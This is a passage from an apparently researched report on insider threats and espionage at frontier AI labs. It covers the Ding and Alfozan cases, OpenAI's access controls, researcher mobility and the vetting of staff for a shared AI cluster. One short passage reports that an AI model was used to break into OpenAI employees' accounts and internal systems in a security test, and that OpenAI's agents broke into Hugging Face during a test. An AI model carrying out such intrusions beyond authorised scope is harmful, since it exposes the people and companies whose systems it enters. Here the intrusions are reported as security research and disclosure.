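The harder problem in Ding's case, as German prosecutors had found with Schaab, was that the heavier charge was written for people who serve a foreign state and fits poorly when someone steals for his own business. In July 2026 the Justice Department also dropped a fifteen-year-old espionage case in the same federal district against Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company. The law firm Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* described the criminal courts as often the hardest place to get a result. Such cases can succeed, and in 2014 a court in that district sentenced Walter Liew to fifteen years for economic espionage. But an engineer thinking of stealing for his own start-up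 would be more likely to consider Ding's twelve months.

The comparison with Urenco has limits because Google alone owned its secrets. It could lock Ding's laptop, search his records and go to the FBI without consulting anyone. Partners in a shared cluster would have had to decide whether the upload of 2 December was suspicious enough to report to each other. Once Ding had given an explanation and signed a statement, the country employing him might have treated the matter as closed, as the Dutch did with Khan in 1975.

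There is also no public proof that anyone used Google's files. Fondo told the jury that Ding had not used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them. Prosecutors replied with a timeline in which Ding uploaded more documents whenever investors asked for technical detail, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The timeline suggests he used the files to prepare his pitches, but it doesn't show that he built a supercomputer with them. The State Department declared that Zhisuan had engaged in the theft or benefited from it, but it did not have to prove this at a trial. Khan's years in Amsterdam led to a working enrichment plant in Pakistan, whereas Zhisuan had been pitching to MiraclePlus's investors for only about six weeks when the FBI seized its founder's devices.

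## OpenAI: broad internal access and the recording device of 2026

At Ding's trial the two sides disagreed about how many Google employees could open the documents he had copied. The extent of access at OpenAI is less disputed. Five people familiar with its practices told Reuters that the company kept most of its code in one shared repository, and that anyone with access to the code could read the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones they did not work on. The Indian Express published the report in November 2026.

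This arrangement, called a monorepo, is common among software companies and makes it easy for engineers to find and reuse each other's work. Urenco's partners hoped for a similar benefit from freely exchanging information. OpenAI also used to keep much of its research documentation on GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code, and on Slack, its internal messaging system.

### Years of warnings

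Before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, some employees had complained to senior managers and the board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could learn about OpenAI's technology fairly easily. Some of them came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

In 2023 an outsider broke into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4, its leading model at the time. OpenAI said that the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. That limits the damage, but suggests that staff were discussing sensitive information in channels every employee could read. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, had written a memo that year titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", warning that China could infiltrate the company and study its work. He showed it to some board members after the break-in.

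OpenAI told Reuters that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the shared repository does not contain all its code or the critical details of its models, including the weights. One of the five people agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. Both accounts could be true, because OpenAI did not say how much valuable code was still in the shared repository, and the five may have been describing earlier years. The five were anonymous, so it is hard to tell how recent their knowledge was.

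The size and complexity of the shared repository may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps without supervision, can now sift through that much material. In July 2026 three researchers at Hacktron AI, a security firm, used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. From there, the firm said, they got into some internal systems, including the shared repository. They reported their findings to OpenAI, which thanked them. A malicious intruder could have taken the same route, and when every engineer can see most of the code, an attacker needs to trick only one of them to reach it.

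The same month, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, which drew the attention of state and federal officials. In August, according to one of Reuters' sources, a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work.

### Tenting and its price

By then OpenAI had already begun to compartmentalize its research. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle*, published in July 2025, describes information tenting, under which even senior staff must be formally "read in" to a project before they may see its material or discuss it. This is fairly close to the need-to-know rule that ETC's engineers work under. OpenAI also brought in fingerprint scans and moved sensitive projects to computers with no outside connection.

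The change had reportedly been under way for months and sped up after DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Tenting would not have prevented that, because distillation needs only the answers that any customer can get. OpenAI denied that it was responding to a particular breach.

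City AM, summarising other press reports, said that tenting frustrated some teams and slowed their work together. Nobody seems to have published a measure of the delay. The complaint is plausible, because an engineer who isn't allowed to mention a problem to the person at the next desk will sometimes spend a week on something that person has already solved.

Companies also compete for researchers who are used to discussing their work openly, as in universities. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that competition is so tense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". He meant this as criticism, but a manager might accept his description and still think the choice reasonable, because AI secrets lose their value so quickly.

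### The recorder behind the television

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television. Nine days later, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had joined OpenAI in July 2025, and the company dismissed him.

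Alfozan had studied at MIT and Berkeley and worked for Meta for five years. He worked on OpenAI's product team, according to The Free Press Journal's *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?*, and had been a US permanent resident since 2020. He has pleaded not guilty and is presumed innocent.

Prosecutors set out their first allegations in a criminal complaint. They believe he planted the device around 28 September. They say he had no authority to enter the room, which only executives and their assistants could book, and that he had asked an internal productivity tool about meeting rooms, executives' whereabouts and meetings with outside partners. They also say someone used a chatbot account linked to his wife to ask about building and hiding a recorder. The account shared several identifiers with his own, and some of the questions matched details of the device.

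They say a camera filmed him on 5 October entering the room and looking behind the television. Security staff found a second, similar recorder that day in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building, according to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*.

The complaint also has gaps, as the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* pointed out. The room had no camera in late September, so no footage shows anyone installing the recorder. OpenAI recovered no files from the recorder's memory card. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) captions a 5 October picture as showing him planting the device, but OpenAI had removed it five days earlier, and the complaint alleges only that he looked for it.

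Prosecutors have charged Alfozan only with intercepting oral communications, not with stealing trade secrets, espionage or acting for a foreign government. The charge carries up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. OpenAI said in October that it had no indication he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. His first lawyer, William Pernik, called the allegations "wholly out of character" and asked people not to make assumptions based on his nationality.

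### The argument over Saudi Arabia

Alfozan's contacts in Saudi Arabia have come up mostly in the dispute over bail. Prosecutors said he was in frequent WhatsApp contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who was trying to recruit him for an AI venture there. They also pointed to the one-way tickets that he, his wife and their baby son held for 12 October. His lawyers answered that he had bought the tickets more than two weeks before he allegedly installed the device, and that the family planned to spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room*). They added that he was weeks away from American citizenship.

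Magistrate judge Alex Tse refused Alfozan bail on 19 October, after the Saudi consulate offered to pay his whole bond. "It reads like it's a complete blank check," Tse said of the offer, according to Metz and Mekelburg's *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*. The offer worried Tse because Alfozan would lose none of his own money by fleeing. It is weak evidence that the consulate was involved with the recorder, since a consulate may help a citizen in trouble without having had any part in what he did.

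In November prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including recordings of dozens of meetings at OpenAI in September. The files ran to more than 160 hours and included at least one meeting with representatives of a foreign government, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, citing the Financial Times. Some recordings had AI-generated transcripts and descriptive names, according to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026). Both headlines present the secret recording as fact, but prosecutors still have to prove it.

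If the recorder was planted around 28 September and OpenAI removed it on the 30th, it could not have produced 160 hours of sound or captured meetings from earlier in the month. Either it was there longer than investigators first believed, or most of the recordings came from something else.

The defence said prosecutors had no proof that Alfozan worked for Saudi intelligence, and described him as an overly curious tinkerer. That same month prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage, theft of trade secrets or work as a foreign agent. But at a hearing on 24 November one of them, Nick Parker, said investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. Judge Tse was not persuaded that this justified keeping Alfozan in jail. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of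 Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. He released Alfozan on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew.

The investigation may still lead to other charges. Prosecutors objected that the defence had no basis for assuming it was over, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释* (2026). On 25 November they asked the court to send the defendant back to jail, and the court scheduled a hearing for 3 December. His lawyer said he was complying with all the conditions of his release, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026).

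Vince Chhabria, the judge in Ding's case, has set the trial for 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay. He said in November that he was worried the defence was not getting all the evidence it should, according to *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026).

In 2022 an American jury found Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he had passed on private user data in exchange for hundreds of thousands of dollars. In Alfozan's case, prosecutors have not established that anything reached a foreign government or that the Saudi government had any part in the recording.

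### What dividing files leaves open

Part of the case is useful before any verdict, because someone hid a recorder in that room, whether or not it was Alfozan. Staff used the room to discuss proprietary research, product plans and dealings with governments, according to ANI's *FBI arrests Saudi National for allegedly installing hidden audio recorder*. Executives have to discuss several projects together, including ones whose teams may not talk to each other, so one device in the right room could record more than any single engineer can open on a computer.

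Tenting limits what people may read and whom they may talk to, but it doesn't stop a third party from listening to an authorised conversation. Protecting conversations takes other precautions, such as searching rooms and controlling who enters them. OpenAI found the device in a routine room check, about two days after it was placed if the investigators' date is right. The room seems to have been easier to enter than the booking rule implies, since prosecutors say an unauthorised engineer walked in on 5 October. However, OpenAI may have deliberately left it accessible by then to see who came back.

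Khan carried a writing pad around Almelo, and he had to understand what he saw and decide what to write down. Someone with a recorder doesn't have to do either. Until recently, somebody would still have had to listen to 160 hours of meetings, but software can now turn them into searchable text, so a person can take away a conversation almost as completely as a document.

Alfozan's alleged use of OpenAI's own tools suggests another weakness. Prosecutors say he repeatedly asked Codex, an OpenAI product that staff used to search internal information, about the company's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, a state-backed Saudi AI company. He allegedly asked for any internal context, such as Slack messages, on one of the ministry's visits. Prosecutors also mention access to a folder called "Saudi Gov Docs", according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer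 Alfozan in custody*.

There may be an innocent explanation. Alfozan was OpenAI's only Saudi employee, he knew people who do business between Silicon Valley and Saudi Arabia, and in September he hosted a round table that the minister attended. He might simply have been curious about a visit by people he knew.

Whatever his reasons, an employee could apparently use an ordinary work tool to gather meeting times, likely attendees and background messages with a few questions. Khan needed years to piece together the centrifuge design. With an AI search tool, an employee could assemble a collection in an afternoon that, like Schaab's drawings, reveals more than any single document in it. Each document might have seemed harmless when someone decided who could see it. A company that gives its staff such a tool may need to narrow access that was tolerable when people had to search by hand.

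The same tools can help defenders. OpenAI said it had used AI to work out who planted the recorder, and Alfozan's alleged questions to Codex are now part of the prosecution's evidence. But according to public accounts, OpenAI looked into the questions only after it had found the recorder. To spot them earlier, it would have had to review ordinary employees' questions, and most people who look up an executive's calendar have a legitimate reason, such as booking a meeting.

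### Hiring former spies

Revelio Labs, which tracks hiring, told Reuters that explicit counter-intelligence jobs at frontier AI companies have appeared mostly in the last couple of years. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000, according to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*. OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a former director of the US National Security Agency, on its board in 2024. Anthropic has a former deputy director of the CIA on an advisory council. ASML, the Dutch maker of machines that print chips, hired a former deputy director of Dutch military intelligence.

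OpenAI also trains ordinary staff, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Mint republished in October 2026. In one scenario, a spy keeps turning up at a playground with a child and makes small talk with an employee. OpenAI tells staff not to wear its logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transport and to wipe whiteboards in case cleaners are working for someone else. Anthropic and Google have given their staff similar warnings.

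The cleaners and strangers in these scenarios come from outside the research teams, whereas Khan, the men from MAN and Ding were all colleagues. Aviv Nahum, who runs a company that sells insider-detection software, said that firms tend to check who someone is and then trust what they do, which misses threats that develop later. He has a commercial interest in this view, but his description fits Khan and Ding well.

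Executives may be harder to protect than engineers. Aernout Reijmer, ASML's former head of security, guessed that about 90 per cent of the companies he knows ignore the risk of a spy targeting one of their executives, because the idea sounds like a James Bond film. Kathy Lavinder, who recruits corporate security chiefs, said security teams cannot veto what executives do.

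## Know-how that leaves in memory: Gernot Zippe and AI engineers who change employers

The centrifuge that Urenco guarded had itself come to Western Europe through Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist who worked on it as a prisoner in the Soviet Union and rebuilt it from memory after his release in 1956. AI researchers now routinely take what they know from one company to a rival, and this is mostly legal.

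### Zippe's release and the machine in Virginia

Zippe had studied physics in Vienna and served in the Luftwaffe as a flight instructor and a researcher on radar and propellers. In 1945 the Soviet authorities sent him to a special camp for prisoners with technical skills, according to History News Network's *Who Invented the Centrifuge?*. He later joined a group of German and Austrian scientists under Max Steenbeck who were trying to make the centrifuge work.

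The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, had already tried centrifuges but dropped them in 1944 because its chosen expert, Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia, could not get them to run well enough. *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes research by R. Scott Kemp of Princeton, who found that Steenbeck's group succeeded with a few modest engineering changes. American industry could have made all of these changes during the war. The difference between a working centrifuge and a failed one was therefore small enough for one person to remember.

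In Wellerstein's account, Zippe and his colleagues bargained for an early release by offering to help bring centrifuges to the European market. The Soviet authorities still kept his notes, so he had to draw what he remembered. The Deutsches Museum has four handwritten sheets by Zippe, *Aus der Erinnerung angefertigte Zeichnungen von Zentrifugen* ("drawings of centrifuges made from memory"). Its catalogue dates the original sketches to between 1956 and 1958 and describes these sheets as probably later versions, based on the type of paper.

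American intelligence officers also valued what returning prisoners knew. A once-secret report on the Soviet atomic programme, published by the National Security Archive, relied entirely on testimony from returned German and Austrian scientists and technicians.

In 1958 and 1959 Zippe showed the staff at the University of Virginia how to build a working centrifuge, which Beams had failed to do there. The progress reports seem to have been unclassified. In 1960 the US government recognised that the machine could help other countries get nuclear weapons and moved to classify the research. Zippe could continue it in the United States only if he became an American citizen. He refused and returned to Europe, where he and his colleagues improved the design during the 1960s. Urenco later used the improved design.

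The American condition was an early nationality rule for centrifuge work, and it seems to have backfired. Wellerstein points out that it restricted researchers in the United States while those in Europe had more freedom. By 1960 Zippe had already shown the Virginia laboratory what he knew, so the Americans lost only his future work, which went to the countries that soon founded Urenco.

As far as the record shows, Zippe stole nothing. The Soviet Union let him go and never publicly disputed his story, because the project was secret. Russian accounts now dispute it. They credit the design to Steenbeck and two Soviet physicists, Isaac Kikoin and Evgeni Kamenev, and say Zippe built prototypes for about two years from 1953. If they are right, the case is more worrying for anyone guarding a secret, because a subordinate left with enough knowledge to start again on another continent. Kemp counted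 at least twenty countries that had since built or acquired centrifuge technology, though many had other sources, including Khan.

### What a person can carry

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, is the standard account of the knowledge that weapons documents leave out. In their definition, quoted by Physics Today, explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, and so stored and transferred in a document or computer file, while tacit knowledge has not been written down and perhaps cannot be. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if one generation of designers retired without training another, nuclear weapons would in an important sense become uninvented, and anyone who wanted them back would have to reinvent them in part.

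Mackenzie and Spinardi's best evidence comes from countries that tried to copy the first American bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the design. Soviet scientists were among the best in Europe and had Stalin's full support, but the copy took them four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, an article for a general audience, Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country ruined by war. So missing skill explains only part of the delay.

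The British case is harder to dismiss, and it complicates the idea that skill travels with people. Several British scientists had worked on the American bomb before going home, but Britain still took longer than the Manhattan Project had and ended up with a noticeably different design. By the end, the Los Alamos laboratory had employed several thousand people, many on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. A few returning scientists would have known only the parts they had worked on. Zippe's machine came from a much smaller group, and one member could remember most of it.

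The founding of a second US weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, in 1952 came close to a controlled test of whether documents can replace experience. Livermore's staff could read everything Los Alamos had written, but their first two nuclear tests failed. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal, Dennis attributes the failures to a lack of experience. He adds that Livermore's designers had insisted on trying new materials and methods, so their ambition was also partly responsible.

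Dennis thinks a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but is unlikely to stop it. The surest way to acquire the skill is to hire someone who has it. In the 1930s the Berkeley group that invented the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, published many papers on it, but other laboratories still struggled to build one without a former Berkeley student. Blueprints alone help less. Dennis cites, with some caution, press reports that China gave Pakistan bomb designs and enriched uranium in 1982, and he believes this hardly sped up the Pakistani programme.

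Tacit knowledge can also be built into tools over time. When biologists first learned to copy DNA in a test tube, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could get the reaction to work. Now any laboratory can buy a machine that does it. Know-how in AI seems to go through the same change quickly. An engineer who learns by trial and error how to keep a large training run stable will sooner or later write the fix into the code, and colleagues can then use it without understanding it.

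A researcher who leaves an AI company takes some of both kinds of know-how. An idea that fits into a few sentences, like the ones that worried RAND's experts, is as easy to carry in memory as Zippe's design was. So is the knowledge of which approaches failed, which may never have been written down and can save the next employer months of expensive experiments. The ability to run a frontier training effort from beginning to end is more like the know-how for the bomb. It is spread over a large team, so one person who leaves has only a share of it.

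The two fields differ most in how many people hold the skill. Dennis says that even at the height of the Cold War, the United States had about fifty fully experienced weapons designers, and that turning a very good astrophysicist into one took roughly ten years. A government can keep track of fifty people, but AI companies employ many thousands who know something a rival would want.

### How often AI researchers move

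*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported the newest figures in August. They come from Zeki Data, a British data company that used public information to follow 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Zeki left out managers, executives and interns, and the true number of people in such jobs may be higher.

Of the researchers and engineers who left Google DeepMind in the previous twelve months, 60 per cent went to three direct competitors (25 per cent to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI). In the second quarter of 2023, about twelve people joined DeepMind for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, about two joined for each one who left.

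SignalFire (2025), a report on technology jobs that the venture capital firm SignalFire drew from its own database, gives the share of employees who were still at a company two years after joining. The figures cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. SignalFire invests in the industry it reports on, and outsiders cannot check the figures.

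| Company | Still employed after two years (SignalFire) | People joining for each one leaving (Zeki, in Nolan) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

DeepMind does well in one column and badly in the other, partly because the people in SignalFire's sample had joined by early 2023 and many of DeepMind's well-known departures came later. The other reason is growth, since a company that doubles in size every year will have many more arrivals than departures even if a good number of people leave. Since 2022 the research and engineering staff has grown by about 152 per cent a year at Anthropic and 97 per cent at OpenAI, but only 27 per cent at DeepMind.

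The two sources can be roughly checked against each other. If OpenAI's employees left at a steady pace, SignalFire's figure implies that about 18 per cent left each year. Zeki's growth rate and ratio for OpenAI imply that departures over a year equalled about a fifth of the staff at its start. For Anthropic, the same calculations give about 11 per cent from SignalFire's figure and about 7 per cent from Zeki's. The calculations mix different years and groups of staff, but they suggest that neither source is wildly wrong.

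These rates are not unusual for the technology industry. SignalFire described OpenAI's retention as similar to that of other large technology companies. A year later, SignalFire (2026) put attrition among engineers at twelve such companies, including Alphabet, Apple and Microsoft, at about 9 per cent (presumably per year), the lowest of any corporate function. The report gave no new retention figures for individual AI labs.

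Average tenure doesn't show which departures matter most. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), a study of how advanced AI might develop, the founders of Anthropic had spent two to four years at OpenAI before they left. The founders of Thinking Machines Lab, another start-up by former OpenAI staff, had averaged three to four years there. According to the study, companies in this field constantly absorb new talent while losing "significant operational understanding". Khan's stay at FDO, a little over three years, was about as long as these founders' time at OpenAI.

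People also go back and forth between labs. Fortune (2026) reported that a group of staff left Thinking Machines in January 2026 and that one of them, the researcher Lia Guy, was heading to OpenAI. Movement between older and newer labs is more one-sided. SignalFire found in 2025 that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and nearly eleven times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse. It attributed this partly to Anthropic being new and fashionable and DeepMind having a larger, longer-serving team. Anthropic and OpenAI also recruited from the same companies, most often Google and then Meta, according to The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers.

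An academic study covers a longer period but stops in 2022, before the present hiring race. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses about 535 million employment records to map job changes by AI workers, identified from keywords in job titles and descriptions. The top tenth of hiring companies received 55.8 per cent of the AI workers who changed employers in 2010 and 73 per cent in 2022.

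In the United States, on average 72.6 per cent of the companies most central to the movement of AI workers between employers kept that position from one year to the next, compared with 90.5 per cent for other workers. The rival most likely to hire a departing engineer may therefore not be the one that security staff were watching last year.

The study counts only moves between companies with headquarters in the same market (the United States, Europe or Southeast Asia). It leaves out engineers who go from a Californian company to a Chinese one, which is the move that worries governments most.

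There is less data on moves between countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year alone. This implies a fall of only about 45 per cent before that last year. Such a sudden drop needs another year's data to confirm it. Fortune (2026) noted in April that more researchers were still entering the country than leaving it.

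Most foreign staff in American labs arrived before the drop and brought their own connections. Mint reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ large numbers of foreign nationals and that China supplies much of the world's top AI talent. Some officials in the Trump administration see the employment of Chinese nationals as a security weakness. Most of those employees will never steal anything, but those who go home will take their experience with them.

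### What the law restrains

Much of the AI industry is in California, where the law makes it unusually easy to change employers. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids contracts that stop people from practising a lawful profession, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. A Californian lab therefore cannot keep a researcher from immediately joining a competitor. California's courts have also refused to bar people from a new job merely because they would inevitably draw on what they remember from the old one.

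British courts will enforce a non-compete clause if they find it reasonable. Fortune (2025) reported in June 2025 that Google DeepMind, which is based in London, was holding some researchers to paid non-competes of six to twelve months. These clauses impose a cooling-off period, a time after leaving a job when a person may not work for a competitor or on the same subject, and their knowledge becomes dated in the meantime.

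The clauses can delay a departure but have not stopped DeepMind's staff from leaving, according to Zeki's figures for the following year. Some of those who left worked in the United States, where the British rules would not have applied to them. At a lab with offices in both countries, colleagues on the same project can differ considerably in how free they are to leave.

In California, a company that has lost an employee to a rival can still sue over trade secrets. The law protects a secret even if the person has only memorised it, but it leaves people free to use their general skill and experience. The two are hard to separate when an engineer's skill consists largely of knowing what worked at their last company. Cases over files are much easier to argue, and most known disputes between AI companies are about files.

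xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li, who was alleged to have downloaded confidential material about its Grok models before moving to a competitor, and to have deleted logs to hide it. These allegations come from SC Media's *What the recent xAI case taught us about insider risk*, an opinion column written shortly after the suit, so they show only xAI's side. Mint names the competitor as OpenAI. xAI also sued OpenAI itself, which is a harder claim to make, because a recruit may bring secrets along without the new employer asking for them or using them.

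Apple and OpenAI were also in litigation in October 2026 over claims that poached employees had taken confidential files to their new jobs. An owner would learn little from any of these cases about departures like Zippe's, which leave no download to find.

Companies also have to know what their secrets are before they can defend them. John Carlin, a former Justice Department official, said in Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) that some smaller AI companies he had advised "just haven't thought about it at all". He recommended that companies start by listing their confidential data and who can open it. Such a list would help in court, but it would leave out know-how that nobody has written down.

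China has reportedly gone further and discouraged some of its leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers from travelling to the United States. Unlike a trade secret suit, a travel restriction also covers what people remember, because it limits where they can go. The Soviet Union used a far harsher version when it held Zippe for about eleven years, which kept his knowledge in the country until 1956. But such a restriction works only while it lasts. It may also make it harder to attract new specialists, which a jointly owned project would have to consider.

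### Whether AI know-how leaks faster than centrifuge know-how

Andrew Grotto, a former White House cybersecurity official, said in the Axios article that someone who steals secrets from a chip manufacturer must still build the hardware, but AI innovations are code, "and those innovations can be repurposed pretty rapidly". His argument is stronger for people who change jobs than for thieves. A researcher who goes from DeepMind to Anthropic joins a company that already has the chips, data and colleagues to try out an idea at once, with no need to smuggle parts or set up a dummy company.

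A secret is also harder to keep when more people know it. A centrifuge design could stay within a few firms for years. An AI lab that trains a new model every few months may need hundreds of people to know how it was done, and if about one in ten of them leaves each year, some will regularly go to rivals.

Three things weaken the claim. Most recipients lack the computing power to use a training method. Linwei Ding, as far as is known, never produced a working system from the Google files he took. Using a method may also take a team. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on the protein-prediction system AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, and two fellow AlphaFold researchers soon followed. Jeff Dean left in August with three colleagues to found a start-up. Friendship may partly explain these group departures, but experienced people evidently do not expect to do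 everything alone.

AI know-how also loses its value sooner. From 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months. At that pace, by the time a researcher has sat out a twelve-month non-compete, the same result takes only about a third as much computing power. Their old recipe will have lost much of its advantage, though their judgement about what to try next should have lasted better.

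DeepMind's rules suggest how long it thinks its secrets are worth keeping. It uses non-competes of up to a year, and the Financial Times first reported in April 2025 that it had also introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. After six months, the company may publish what a departing employee could have told a rival. By contrast, the centrifuge drawings that Karl Heinz Schaab sold seven years after he left MAN were still a great help to Iraq.

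Comparisons between AI and centrifuges often go wrong because they set the best-equipped AI recipient against the worst-equipped buyer of centrifuge designs. Zippe's hosts in Virginia had workshops, money and years of experience with the machine, and within about two years of his release he was showing them how to build a good one. Pakistan took longer because it had to create much of the industry around the designs that Khan brought. A country with no large computing facilities that hired an AI researcher today would be in Pakistan's position, and might be worse off, because the researcher's know-how would be going out of date while the country bought the many chips it needed.

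So AI know-how probably does become useful within months when an engineer moves between well-equipped labs, but this is doubtful elsewhere. A shared AI cluster would be exposed because its owners would include several countries with their own computing facilities. An engineer from one of them could go home and immediately use what they had learned, perhaps with their government's approval.

### What mobility is good for

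Most of the knowledge AI researchers take from one employer to another does no harm, and much of it helps, which is a reason not to discourage them from moving. Companies have long learned by hiring people from better-informed competitors, and the work of Li and colleagues suggests that AI companies benefit from this too. Among companies with AI workforces of similar size, those more central in the network of job changes tended to have a higher market value the following year, by about 2.3 per cent for each standard deviation of centrality.

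This is an association, and investors may simply favour companies known for hiring AI talent. But the study also found that companies whose position improved sharply later gained value compared with similar companies, which makes a real effect more plausible. The benefit extends beyond technology companies. In 2022 JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors were among the ten most central employers in the American network, while Airbus, Siemens and Volkswagen ranked in the top five in Europe.

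*AI Spillover is Different* (2025), a study of job moves by about 1.2 million American AI workers between 2010 and 2023, also links such moves to gains in productivity, especially where the companies are flat and lean. It treats one company as connected to another for five years after hiring even one AI worker from it. Five years is a long time in a field where recipes go out of date so fast, but much of what the worker brings is probably general skill, which lasts longer.

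Mobility also lets researchers leave to pursue ideas that their employer won't. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on game-playing systems such as AlphaGo, left after nearly thirteen years to found Ineffable Intelligence in London, which raised $1.1 billion in its first round. Without the freedom to leave, some researchers would have had to drop their plans or stay and resent it.

Resentment is also a security problem. Bruno Stemmler and Schaab both felt that MAN had treated them badly, and the German centrifuge industry was so small that they had few other places to use their skills. An AI engineer with the same grievance can usually get a better-paid job at a rival within weeks. The old employer then loses some know-how, but the engineer may also have one less reason to sell secrets to a foreign government. The evidence for this is only a handful of cases, and Ding took Google's files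 even though he had a good job there.

Restrictions can also drive away the people whose know-how they are meant to protect. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, noticed that DeepMind began to lose ground as a destination for researchers around the time it tightened its publication rules, and his company suspects that the rules weakened one of the lab's main attractions. Current and former employees gave Nolan other reasons, including better pay elsewhere, low morale and the lab's turn towards commercial products, so the embargo was probably only a small part of the cause. Even so, a lab loses more than it gains if it keeps its methods secret for six months and the people who devised them leave.

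## Who would vet the staff of a jointly owned AI cluster

The owners of a shared cluster could do little about what people remember after they leave, but they could decide whom to let in. Who would vet the staff is unsettled. Of two recent proposals for developing frontier AI jointly, one leaves vetting to a single country and the other does not raise it.

### What the proposals provide for

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading Western AI companies. It compares the partnership with the Joint Strike Fighter, a combat aircraft that the United States developed with money and resources from allies. The partners would jointly pay for clusters that might cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The clusters would be in the United States, and American security agencies would run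 their physical, cyber and personnel security.

This is Belfield's answer to an American worry that every ally in the project gives foreign spies another way in. He ranks the partnership as more secure than a company's project and less secure than a purely national one. His discussion of security does not cover whether a Dutch or Japanese engineer would need an American clearance, or what a partner could do if the Americans refused one. He expects the US government to take the main decisions and consult the others, so a refusal would presumably stand. He also considers sending the trained model's weights to licensed organisations in each member country, in which case some of the people with access to them would work outside the American system.

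*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a multinational AI project without the United States or China. An AI governance group at Oxford published the memo, which its 29 signatories address to "bridge powers", countries with real strengths in AI but too small to stay at the frontier alone. They do not mention vetting or clearances. They come closest when they write that the terms of membership should take national security risks into account and that members must protect the industrial secrets they develop together.

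They do plan to "call home" leading researchers to staff the cluster. By their count, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers either come from a country other than the United States and China or work in one. Many of them presumably work for American companies now. A French researcher who left at 22 and has spent fifteen years in California would be a citizen of a member state, but the French authorities might know very little about her adult life.

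The omission is understandable in a short memo meant to persuade governments, but vetting affects who would join such a project and how much its members would trust one another. The published Treaty of Almelo left a similar gap on nationality.

### What a government check adds

An ordinary company check covers criminal records and past employment. According to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a government investigation for a security clearance also covers a person's finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug and alcohol use, mental health treatment and social media. The candidate fills in long forms, gives fingerprints and may have to take a polygraph test. A candidate who lies can face legal consequences as well as lose the job.

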